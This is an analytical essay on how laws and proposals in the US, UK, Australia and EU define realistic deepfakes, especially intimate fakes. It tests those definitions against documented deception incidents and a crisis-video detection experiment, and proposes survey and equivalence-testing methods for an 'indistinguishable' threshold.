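Mohlin's definition doesn't fit her argument as well as she suggests. If poor quality doesn't lessen the violation, it is unclear why a cartoon style should. She says that Kissinger may have felt offended, whereas victims of intimate fakes suffer sexual exploitation and harassment. That difference is plausible for those two cases, but a classmate could use a sexual cartoon to harass a teenage girl. Keren-Paz counts drawings as known fakes and would leave courts to separate satire from abuse. Mohlin excludes drawings by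 definition, which makes the rule clearer to artists but leaves the girl to rely on harassment law.

A better reason for treating photorealistic images differently is that they can deceive people once they lose their labels. Somebody who crops out the word "AI" turns a known fake into a deceptive one, as happened in effect when Musk reposted Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris without its label. Cropping a cartoon doesn't make it look like a photograph. On this view, "realistic" is a test of how much further damage an image could do once it leaves its original setting.

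The word "realistic" is still vague at the lower end. A crude collage of two photographs is made entirely of photographic material but convinces no one. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether it is realistic, and neither Mohlin nor the states she follows specify whose judgment counts.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill the U.S. Senate passed on 13 January 2026, uses the same "indistinguishable" test as the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. An image that meets the bill's definition is covered even if a label, accompanying information, context or setting suggests it is fake. Congress would also declare that labels do not mitigate the harm.

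Mohlin infers from this clause that the existing law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, probably allows a disclaimer as a defence, because senators introduced it after the first DEFIANCE bill and copied that bill's definition without the sentence on labels. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators omit sentences for many reasons. The government's seizure of CFAKE.com suggests that prosecutors disagree with it.

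The DEFIANCE clause solves the problem of labels but possibly not the problem of implausible scenes. A caption or a website's name is a label or a setting, but an absurd event inside the picture is neither, so a defendant could argue that a reasonable person would tell from the content that the image is fake. The people who spread the Swift images, which prompted the bill, might have been able to make that argument. A court could reject it by reading "indistinguishable" as a test of how the picture looks. Mohlin describes the 2024 version as covering unrealistic images, but the text the Senate passed in 2026 doesn't support that reading.

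The bill is broader in other respects:

- **Who can sue.** A person counts as identifiable if her face or another feature appears, or if information displayed with the image identifies her. A caption with her name could therefore be enough.
- **Whom she can sue.** She could sue people who knowingly share a forgery, make or possess one in order to share it, or ask for and receive one. She could also sue someone who made a forgery without any plan to share it, if the maker at least recklessly disregarded that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. Keren-Paz would generally exempt that last group.
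- **What she can recover.** Damages are $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She can instead claim her actual losses, including the defendant's profits.

The House of Representatives had not voted on the bill by early December 2026, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends.

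### The NO FAKES Act and identifiability

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would move further from requiring deception by giving everyone a property right in their own voice and visual likeness. The right covers a "digital replica", a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person, even if nobody believes it is genuine. The bill rules out disclaimers as a defence, so a singer could sue over a cloned performance that its publisher had openly advertised as AI-made.

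The two conditions are distinct, since the voice-clone experiments described earlier showed that a replica can be readily identifiable as a particular person and still fairly easy to recognize as synthetic. Identifiability should also be the more durable condition as generators improve, because a more realistic fake of a woman is no harder for her friends to recognize as her.

But identifiability, like realism, depends on who is looking, and the bill does not specify whose view counts. A stranger can identify Taylor Swift, while perhaps only classmates and relatives can identify a teenager in a small town. Their reactions will also hurt the teenager most, so a court should ask whether they would recognize her.

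Resemblance can be accidental too. In *O'Shea v. MGN* (2001), an English judge dismissed a defamation claim by a woman who looked like a model in a pornographic advertisement, because the publisher could not have foreseen that readers would take the model for her. Keren-Paz would allow a privacy claim over an invented character whom people reasonably take to be a real woman. The NO FAKES Act would excuse a purely coincidental resemblance only if the person lacks public recognition or her likeness lacks commercial value. It would also hold publishers other than qualifying online services liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that they were using an unauthorized replica.

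The bill limits this broad right by exempting news, commentary, satire, parody and historical or biographical works. A documentary loses its exemption if the replica creates the false impression that the person took part, so deception still matters in deciding whether a documentary is exempt. The exemptions do not apply to depictions of sexually explicit conduct, as federal criminal law defines it. That definition does not cover every nude, so a realistic but non-explicit nude of a politician might still qualify as satire.

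Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026. The vote was unanimous, although the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that some senators worried about legitimate speech. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

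### Offences that depend on what an image appears to show

In England and Wales it is an offence to share, without consent, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The law covers computer-made images that appear to be photographs or films. In early 2026, soon after the Grok episode began, the government brought into force an offence of creating or requesting such an image of an adult without consent. Keren-Paz, writing before that change, opposed criminalizing images that people make for themselves.

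This test excludes drawings of adults, though English law separately bans some drawn images of child sexual abuse. The test resembles Mohlin's "realistic" test more than the American "indistinguishable" one, because an image can have the appearance of a photograph even if a careful viewer would find a flaw. The wording doesn't settle how the test applies to an image captioned as not being a photograph.

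Australia's 2024 offence covers sexual material that "depicts, or appears to depict" an adult, whether or not someone used technology to create or alter it. The material does not have to look like a photograph. The law protects some legitimate uses by exempting transmission that a reasonable person would consider acceptable in the circumstances. To apply that exemption, a jury judges the defendant's conduct, which is a more familiar task than predicting what other people can see.

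A European Union directive on violence against women, also from 2024, requires member states to criminalize publishing material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, without consent and where serious harm is likely. They have until June 2027 to comply.

### One labelled image under each definition

Suppose a man makes a photorealistic image of a former colleague in a sexual act and posts it publicly without her consent. Her face is clearly visible, and "AI-generated" runs across the bottom in large letters. Most viewers would take the image for a photograph if it had no label, but nobody does with the label there. The last column applies the same definitions to an obvious digital cartoon of the same scene.

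| Law or proposal | Test | Labelled realistic image | Digital cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (crime) | Indistinguishable to a reasonable person | Unclear: is the label part of "the whole"? | Not covered |
| California criminal law | A reasonable person would believe it authentic | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Louisiana | Falsely appears authentic to a reasonable observer | Not covered if the label is clear and always visible | Not covered |
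| Indiana | Made or modified with software | Covered | Covered |
| Florida | What the image shows; disclaimers are no defence | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Mohlin's proposal | Realistic depiction; disclaimers are no defence | Covered | Not covered |
| DEFIANCE bill | Indistinguishable, ignoring labels and context | Covered | Not covered |
| NO FAKES bill | Highly realistic and readily identifiable | Covered | Not covered |
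| England and Wales | Appears to be a photograph or film | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Australia | Appears to depict the person | Covered | Possibly covered |

The man's label could protect him from prosecution in Louisiana, even though his colleague would have to face the same people at work as in Florida. If someone else cropped out the label and reposted the image, that person might be the only one who broke Louisiana's law.

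A woman shown in a fake intimate image may be able to have it taken down even if it is labelled as fake. If the FTC is right that the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*'s removal provisions cover fakes, they cover labelled ones too, because they make no exception for labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would not help her, since it exempts personal use, and a business that published the same image would comply by labelling it.

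## Deception cases tested against the standards

Each of the eight fakes below could do damage only if somebody believed it, or at least could not rule out that it was real, whereas a sexual fake can hurt the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Lawmakers wrote tests of realism with cases like these eight in mind, so the standards ought to work well on them.

### The Pikesville recording

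In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. One copy approached two million views within hours, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. Eiswert went on leave and police guarded his house (Fortune, 2024). He had recently raised concerns about the work of the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. More than three months after the recording spread, police arrested Darien for making it.

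Siwei Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the recording sounded a little flat and showed signs of editing. Four of the five detectors his team tried rated it 99% likely to be AI-generated, and the fifth rated it 74% likely. But a Baltimore man who compared the clip with real recordings of Eiswert told the BBC that they sounded the same. The clip mentioned staff by name, and it matched the racism he had experienced himself.

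By contrast, Rahul Sood of Pindrop, a company that sells detection software, wrote that its system found with 97% confidence that the voice was not synthetic. Pindrop concluded that somebody had cut up genuine speech. Of the two outside experts whom detectives consulted, one found traces of AI-generated content, while the other, Hany Farid, found several recordings spliced together.

All these examiners agreed that somebody had doctored the clip, so it would not count as indistinguishable under an expert standard. The court's view of which software was used would have determined whether a rule covering only AI-made media applied.

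### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. It concerned a secret transaction and looked like phishing, according to Kong in *‘Everyone looked real’*. The worker then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He put his suspicions aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers, Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*. The fraud lasted about a week, until he checked with head office.

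Everyone on the call except the victim was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that, according to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from YouTube footage and the fakes never conversed with the victim. Prakash suggests asking a suspicious caller to turn their head, because the software may distort a face in profile. A recording could not have responded to any request, so one question might have ended the fraud however realistic the faces were.

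Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, describes the crime as "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). He later spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with free software, and did not find it particularly convincing.

### The Lancaster bridge

The picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster spread online after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake on 3 December 2025. Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

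Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025) describes Network Rail as having fallen for a hoax. But in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the minister Lord Hendy said Network Rail had treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff stopped the trains and looked for other evidence, such as drivers' reports and camera footage.

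By that account, nobody had to believe the picture. Railway staff will stop trains even if they think a report of a broken bridge is probably false, because the consequences of a mistake are so serious. The picture only had to be plausible enough that staff could not dismiss it, which is a much lower bar than "indistinguishable".

It is also uncertain how the picture was made. The law firm CMS, in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), noted that its precise origin was unverified and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. According to GDN Online, a BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which identified places where it might have been manipulated.

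### Familiar voices

*When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a case from Kolkata, reported in August 2026, in which a 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance named Ajoy. The caller said a relative was in hospital and needed money. The man sent Rs 95,990, roughly US$1,000, in less than an hour. He then contacted the real Ajoy, who had not made the call.

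Other criminals have used the same method. In October 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) described a fraud on a parent, and *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reported that fraudsters had imitated a particular sheriff. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. That fits the experiment in which listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

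Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, residents received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote, according to TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal racist audio stokes AI alarm*. The state's attorney general estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. There is no good evidence that the calls changed turnout.

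### A crude fake

In May 2019 a Facebook page posted a video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the U.S. House, seemed to slur her words as if drunk. The Washington Post found that it was genuine footage slowed to about 75% of its original speed. The page's copy had more than two million views within days. Making it did not require AI, and anyone could expose it by playing the original. Facebook reduced the video's reach and showed fact-checks beside it, but did not remove it.

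The table adds the two videos that went before Meta's Oversight Board. The Haifa video is from 2025. The best evidence on war footage from 2026 is an experiment with generated clips, described below.

| Incident | Medium and quality | Who believed it | Time until exposure | Damage | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi, May 2019 | Real video, slowed; crude | An unknown share of over two million views | A day or two | Her reputation; nobody measured the effect | The original footage |
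| Biden calls, January 2024 | Cloned voice | Unknown | About a day | No measured effect on turnout | Recipients' complaints |
| Pikesville, January 2024 | Audio with audible edits | Students, neighbours, many online | Over three months | Threats, police guard, leave from work | Police inquiry and outside analysts |
| Arup, January 2024 | Recorded group video; police called it convincing | One finance worker | About a week | HK$200 million | A check with head office |
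| "Duterte rally", 2025 | Real Serbian footage with false sound | Unknown | Fact-checkers never reviewed this copy | Nobody measured it | Similar videos already rated false |
| Haifa, June 2025 | Synthetic video with visible flaws | Some users | Copies still unlabelled weeks later | False alarm in wartime; nobody measured it | AFP and commenters |
| Lancaster, December 2025 | Still image, probably AI | Rail staff could not rule it out | About 90 minutes | 32 services delayed | Inspection of the bridge |
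| Kolkata, 2026 | Cloned voice by phone | A man of 67 | Under an hour | Rs 95,990 | A call to the real person |

In most of these cases, a source outside the fake exposed it, such as the real person, the original footage or the bridge. Close inspection of the item was the main means of detection only in the Haifa case and, in part, in Pikesville.

### What each standard would have covered

The next table applies the standards to the eight incidents. The fifth column assumes a rule that covers whatever detection software flags.

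| Incident | Ordinary viewer | Foreseeable audience | Expert | Software flags it | AI made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi | Probably | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Biden calls | Probably | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| Pikesville | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the tool | Disputed |
| Arup | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| "Duterte rally" | Unclear | Yes | No | Doubtful | Not established |
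| Haifa | Unclear | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| Lancaster | Probably | Yes | Probably not | A chatbot suspected it | Suspected |
| Kolkata | Yes | Yes | Nothing to examine | Nothing to examine | Suspected |

The foreseeable-audience standard covers all eight fakes, which is almost inevitable because each was listed for deceiving or alarming someone. It is less clear whether the ordinary-viewer standard covers the Haifa and Duterte videos, in which observant people could spot odd birds or Serbian flags.

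The expert standard does worst because no case clearly meets it, even though the fakes together cost a company US$25.6 million, put a school principal in danger and stopped a railway line. These cases support the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Gorham* that imitations harm people who are not experts.

An origin-based rule misses the Pelosi video and probably the Duterte one, which needed only ordinary editing. In the Lancaster, Pikesville and Kolkata cases, an enforcer would first have to prove that AI was involved. That would be especially hard in Kolkata, since victims rarely record phone calls.

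Coverage is not the same as protection, and a labelling rule would have stopped few of these fakes even if its standard covered them. Fraudsters don't label their work. When the authorities punished somebody, they relied on laws that had nothing to do with realism:

- The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates U.S. telephone services, fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID.
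- Darien received four months in jail for disturbing school operations, The Banner reports. He entered an Alford plea, which means that he did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him.

This outcome was not obvious at first in the Pikesville case. Before Darien's arrest, a vice chair of the American Bar Association's criminal justice section told The Banner that she couldn't think of a charge that would fit.

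The table also leaves out harmless fakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform hosts 10,000 photorealistic AI clips, of which 100 would seriously mislead somebody about something important. A standard that covers 95 of those 100 and 60% of the other 9,900 covers 6,035 clips, only 1.6% of which are harmful. Any test of realism will have this problem if most realistic synthetic media is harmless, because realism is close to a necessary condition for harm by deception but a poor predictor of it.

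### The crisis-video experiment

The largest test of fakes like the Haifa video is *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, published in August 2026. The study used 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents, political events and similar subjects. An AI model described each clip, and nine video generators continued the scene from that description and the clip's first frame, producing 16,056 synthetic clips without sound. This imitates someone who uses a news photograph to fabricate what happened next.

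Twenty students labelled clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated", with three students judging each clip. They could replay the clip and look at a sheet of 16 still frames. They called 60.3% of the synthetic clips generated, 33.9% real and 5.8% uncertain. They called 71.9% of the authentic clips real, 22.8% generated and 5.3% uncertain. The detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 37.5 percentage points, and the two rates give a d′ of about 1.0, so on average the students could see a clear difference.

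The results varied widely by generator.

| Generator | Called generated | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| Wan2.2 | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| Wan2.2 Lightning | 66.6% | 28.5% |
| LTX | 64.6% | 30.3% |
| Hailuo | 63.0% | 31.8% |
| Runway | 59.7% | 34.8% |
| HappyHorse | 55.9% | 37.2% |
| Kling | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 51.9% |
| Authentic clips | 22.8% | 71.9% |

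If an item counts as deceptive when more than half of viewers take it for real, an average clip from Seedance 2.0 qualifies and one from Kling just misses, which is a small difference on which to base a legal duty. Under the foreseeable-audience standard, clips from all nine generators would probably qualify, because the students' judgments varied so much. One student caught only 18.8% of the synthetic clips, while another caught 87.5%. The share of authentic clips that individual students accepted as real ranged from 13.7% to 93.3%.

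Three features of the experiment make it hard to apply these rates to a news feed. About nine in ten of the clips were synthetic, and students who noticed this may have answered "generated" more readily, which would raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The authentic clips averaged about ten seconds and ran up to fifteen, while the researchers aimed for two to eight seconds in the synthetic ones, so length could have been a clue. The students also saw no captions, comments or account names.

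The first three students all accepted 1,080 synthetic clips as real, and two further reviewers then both accepted 633 of those, about 4% of all the synthetic clips. Half of the 633 came from Kling and Seedance 2.0.

Detection software was of little help with those clips or with the rest. Seven conventional detectors, set to wrongly flag 5% of authentic clips, caught an average of 6.7% of the clips from open-source generators and 4.4% of those from commercial ones, about what random scores would achieve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose AI model in the test, averaged about 63% accuracy across authentic and synthetic clips. It caught only 34.3% of the 633 clips that had fooled everyone, compared with 49.9% of a comparable mix of clips. GPT-5.5 called almost everything real and caught less than 5% of the fakes.

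Another detector, Skyra, seemed to do much better, but apparently because it had learned that five-second videos are fake. It receives each frame with its time in the clip, and more than half of the synthetic clips in its training data ended at exactly five seconds, against 4% of the real ones. When the researchers made one generator's clips about five seconds long, the share that one version of Skyra caught rose from 33.8% to 96.4%. When they replaced the times with frame numbers, its accuracy fell to about 54%. A rule based on Skyra's score would have let a forger avoid the law by trimming a clip.

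### From the file to the feed

The researchers then simulated reposting by altering clips of 150 of the real events, along with a synthetic version of each event from every generator. The table gives the average for detectors built on vision-language models and trained to spot synthetic video (two versions of Skyra, each with two kinds of time label, and a detector called BusterX++).

| Treatment | Synthetic clips caught |
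|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Compressed twice | 29.9% |
| Compressed, with a news badge added | 14.0% |
| Compressed, at half size | 7.9% |
| All of these, plus a lower frame rate | 1.4% |

Compression alone accounts for about a third of the loss. Adding a small news logo to the corner changes nothing in the scene, but it roughly halved the share of fakes caught and raised the share of authentic clips accepted from 79.1% to 88.5%. The researchers did not test whether people respond to the logo in the same way.

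Nor did they test the other treatments on people, though a small, blurred and jerky clip presumably gives them less to notice as well.

### Context, urgency, victim and channel

If realism predicts harm poorly, context may be the strongest candidate for a better predictor. All eight fakes fitted something people already knew or suspected: an earthquake, a war, an arrest, an election, a rumour about a politician or a familiar kind of emergency. The picture of the bridge would probably not have stopped any trains in an ordinary week. In Pikesville, context still mattered after the recording was exposed, and a resident who knew it was fake told the BBC that she was still angry about it.

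Urgency was important in Kolkata, where the victim paid within an hour, and in Lancaster, where staff had to act before they knew the truth. Fakes tend to fail when somebody has time to check. But urgency does not explain the Pikesville recording, which people believed for months. Arup's worker also had about a week, and secrecy may have mattered more there, since a secret transaction gives an employee a reason not to ask colleagues.

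The fraudsters behind the largest financial loss, at Arup, succeeded because they chose their victim. They knew which worker could move money and whose orders he would follow. They needed to fool one person on one call, so whether the same video would fool an average member of the public is almost irrelevant. Fraud of this kind also works without synthetic media. In 2024 the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose by email as an executive or supplier. At Arup, however, the message alone had made the worker suspicious, and the video call helped overcome his suspicion. This is the best evidence among these cases that realism itself did damage.

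In at least four of the incidents, the fake came through a trusted channel. The Biden calls displayed a party official's number, the Arup fakes appeared in a company meeting, the Haifa video came from a page posing as a news outlet, and the Pikesville clip was emailed to teachers before it spread on social media, including on an Instagram page with about 370,000 followers. Judging realism requires predicting what people will perceive, but an investigator can check directly whether a caller ID or a claim to be a news outlet is false.

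None of the four features is sufficient alone. Most urgent messages, company meetings and wartime videos are genuine, so a rule based on one of these features would cover much honest speech. The features are more useful combined with realism. On the invented platform above, suppose that 80 of the 95 harmful clips and 5% of the 5,940 harmless ones also meet a second condition, such as claiming to show a current emergency. A rule that adds this condition covers 377 clips, of which 21% are harmful, compared with 1.6% without it.

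### Fakes that nobody exposed

These incidents are on record because somebody discovered the deception. A fake that nobody doubted would be recorded as a genuine event, or not at all. This biases the comparison especially against the expert standard, because fakes that fool examiners are the least likely to be discovered.

Suppose an examiner could recognize 70 of 100 damaging fakes. If 60 of those 70 are discovered, but only 5 of the other 30 are, the record contains 65 cases. An examiner could recognize 60 of them, or 92%, compared with 70% of all the fakes. The "no" answers in the expert column are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

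The record is incomplete in other ways. Greig believes that frauds like Arup's happen more often than many people realize, and companies have reason to keep quiet about them. Small losses rarely make the news. Failed fakes are also missing, so nobody can tell whether successful fakes differ from failed ones in realism or in context. The record may also include cases that didn't involve AI, because journalists and victims can mistake a skilled human mimic or a conventional edit for it.

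Researchers running an experiment know which items are fake, so they can count the ones that go undetected. They can show that 633 synthetic clips got past five reviewers, whereas a list of scandals includes only fakes that were exposed. But the experiment can't show how much damage those clips would have done.

### When the footage is real

Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that AI had produced a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, although thousands of people attended and other cameras recorded the same crowd.

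The most direct evidence is in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw a response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation kept more support than those who did not, among both their own party's voters and others. These false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. The experiments took place before video generators became as good as they are now, so video evidence may have become easier to deny.

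In the crisis-video experiment, students called 22.8% of authentic clips generated. If viewers had the same error rates and one in ten clips of a crisis were synthetic, about 77% of the clips they called generated would be genuine. The students knew they were looking for fakes and saw mostly fakes, so ordinary viewers would make fewer such accusations. But the experiment still suggests that someone denying an atrocity could find some viewers ready to believe that authentic footage was generated.

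Training people to spot fakes may also make them more likely to mistake real images for fakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* cites an earlier experiment in which training raised people's accuracy on synthetic faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5 points.

Pikesville is a counterexample, because the claim of fakery was true and many people rejected it. Eiswert's union representative said at once that the recording was probably AI-generated, but when The Banner published this, many readers took it for an excuse. People seem to accept such a claim when it fits what they already think of the speaker, which would make the dividend larger for a politician with loyal supporters than for a little-known school principal.

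None of the realism triggers applies when someone falsely calls a genuine recording fake, because each one requires a piece of synthetic media, and here there is none to label or remove. The ordinary-viewer and foreseeable-audience standards apply only when people wrongly believe a fake. The deception is in the liar's words, which a law on synthetic media does not cover and which the First Amendment often protects in the United States.

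Examiners and software can help rebut a false denial, but neither is decisive. An examiner who finds no sign of manipulation has not proved that there was none. Software errors can also help the liar, who can run a genuine clip through several detectors and publish only the result that labels it fake. Pindrop's disagreement with Lyu's detectors shows that such tools can give contradictory results for the same file, each with high confidence.

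When a politician falsely dismisses a genuine recording as synthetic, the lie can be refuted with positive evidence that the recording is real, such as the original file, footage from a second camera or a witness. Supporters of labelling might argue that it helps indirectly, because if nearly all synthetic media carried a mark, an unmarked clip would be more credible and a denial less so. But forgers have good reason to avoid or remove marks, so the politician could claim that a forger had done so in this case.

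## How to write the threshold

Anyone drafting a rule on synthetic media has to settle seven things: the harm the rule targets, the observer, the viewing conditions, the effect of labels and context, the measure of indistinguishability, who must prove the case and how fast, and when lawmakers will review the rule. Courts, platforms and publishers will decide whatever the drafter leaves open, often in different ways.

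### Seven choices

The harm comes first because it determines whether the rule needs a test of realism. Drafters who leave it out tend to rely on intent to deceive, which is too broad by itself. Texas once defined a "deep fake video" as one made with intent to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. Mohlin points out that this definition would cover Kanye West's 2016 music video *Famous*, which used no software to alter anyone's likeness but showed nude wax models of celebrities in deliberately grainy footage.

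The observer should be the person or group whose reaction causes the harm. That is the target in a fraud, the likely audience when the issue is labeling, and the victim's acquaintances when the issue is whether an intimate image identifies her. If a law refers only to "a person", each side in a dispute can pick a viewer who supports its case. The crisis-video experiment showed that individual viewers differ enough to allow this.

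Viewing conditions can change a result just as much. People catch far more fakes when researchers tell them to look for them, so a publisher could truthfully report a high detection rate for a clip that fools most of its actual audience. The rule should therefore require testing at the size, length and sound level at which people will encounter the clip, without warning viewers that it may be fake.

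A disclosure duty has to ignore the label when deciding whether content needs one. Otherwise, a labeled deepfake would no longer need its label, because the label stops people from believing it. The drafter must also define what counts as a label. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a notice that people can easily miss, such as one hidden in a menu, is not enough. A notice at the start of a video is also not enough if viewers are likely to join partway through.

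The measure is the statistic used to decide whether a fake counts as indistinguishable. "Indistinguishable" could mean that most viewers believe the fake, that a minority of a set size does, or that viewers flag fakes no more often than real items. These definitions give very different results.

The faster a remedy has to work, the less proof a rule can require. A woman who wants an image taken down within 48 hours has no time to commission a survey, so a rule that required one would be useless to her. A prosecutor has months to prepare and should have to prove more. If a rule doesn't assign the burden of proof, the burden usually falls on the person who brings the complaint, who may be the least able to pay for a test.

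The last choice is when the rule takes effect and when it must be reviewed. The European Commission does not require labels on deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, which spares publishers from searching their archives. It promises to review its guidelines "as soon as necessary" but sets no date. That is tolerable for guidance, which officials can replace quickly, but a numerical threshold in a statute could stay there for decades.

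### Testing whether viewers can tell

Failing to find a difference is not enough to show that a fake is indistinguishable. If viewers flag 5 of 20 fakes and 5 of 20 real clips, the rates are identical, but with so few clips the true gap could easily be 20 points in either direction. If a rule accepted "no significant difference" as proof, the smallest and worst studies would be the most likely to satisfy it.

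An equivalence test avoids this. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate that will still count as no real difference. The tester then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the fakes pass as indistinguishable. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One rules out a gap above the margin and the other a gap below its negative.)

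The results that Shykula and colleagues published for the image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3 show how this works. Students flagged 27 of 107 fakes (25.2%) and 276 of 1,150 real clips (24.0%), so the gap is 1.2 points. Its standard error is

√(0.252 × 0.748 / 107 + 0.240 × 0.760 / 1,150) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points.

Multiplying by 1.645 gives 7.2 points on either side, so the interval runs from about −6 to +8. The clips pass with a 10-point margin but fail with a 5-point one. The tester must therefore fix the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise they could choose the verdict by choosing the margin.

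The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every answer as independent. Many students seem to have taken the test more than once, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the standard error were about 22% larger, the clips would fail the 10-point test too.

Failing an equivalence test does not show that people can tell the difference. For example, students flagged 33.6% of Wan 2.2's image-to-video clips, and the interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 17 points. The gap could be above or below 10 points, so whether the clips count as distinguishable depends on who has the burden of proof. For Veo 3.1, the interval runs from about 16 to 31 points, so those clips are distinguishable whoever has the burden.

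More judgments would narrow the intervals. A study with similar false-alarm rates would need about 1,250 judgments of fakes and 1,250 of real clips to give perfect fakes a four-in-five chance of passing a 5-point test.

A rule about deception should also use only the upper end of the interval. Ordinary viewers flagged StyleGAN3 faces as fake less often than real faces, so a two-sided test could class the StyleGAN3 faces as distinguishable because they looked too authentic, which would exempt the most deceptive fakes from the rule.

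DF26 contains ten sets of synthetic clips, one for each generator and method. The table shows how many would fall under a rule based on each measure.

| Measure | Sets covered |
|---|---|
| More than 15% of viewers take the clips for real | 10 |
| More than half of viewers take the clips for real | 6 |
| Nobody has shown that the gap exceeds 10 points | 2 |
| Somebody has shown that the gap is under 10 points | 1 |
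| Somebody has shown that the gap is under 5 points | 0 |

All five are defensible readings of words that legislators already use.

### Surveys as evidence of what people believe

Courts have measured the beliefs of ordinary people for decades. In U.S. trademark cases, they ask whether buyers are likely to confuse two brands, and in false-advertising cases, whether a claim misleads a substantial part of its audience. Each side can hire an expert to survey consumers.

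In an early case, the maker of Beefeater gin sued a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. Interviewers showed people the restaurant's sign and asked who was sponsoring it. According to the 1976 decision on Justia, a legal website, 74 of 492 people (15%) named Beefeater gin or linked Beefeater to other liquor. The trial judge called this a small percentage. The appeals court disagreed, though it said the percentage required "may vary from case to case".

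In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an antacid called Mylanta Night Time Strength. About 30% of the people who saw it thought it gave relief all night, compared with fewer than 5% of a control group who saw Mylanta Extra Strength. The difference, 25%, was the share the product had misled. The manufacturer argued that only the name was in dispute and that fewer than 5% had mentioned all-night relief when asked about the name. The court counted answers to all the questions, estimated that the name had misled at least 15%, and held that this was enough.

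Other courts have accepted figures as low as 7.5%, as in a dispute over an orange juice advertisement. But in *1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com* (2013), another appeals court found about 7% insufficient. IPwars' *More ‘fun’ with initial interest confusion* quotes the court's view that results below 10% can be evidence against confusion.

The control group is the most useful part of this method. In *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter of a manual for judges, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) explain that people often guess or answer from what they already believed. They also tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests, which inflates the "yes" share by about 10%. People in a control group make the same errors, so subtracting their results from the test group's removes most of the error. In one trademark case, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group seemed confused,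 leaving 25.4% after subtraction.

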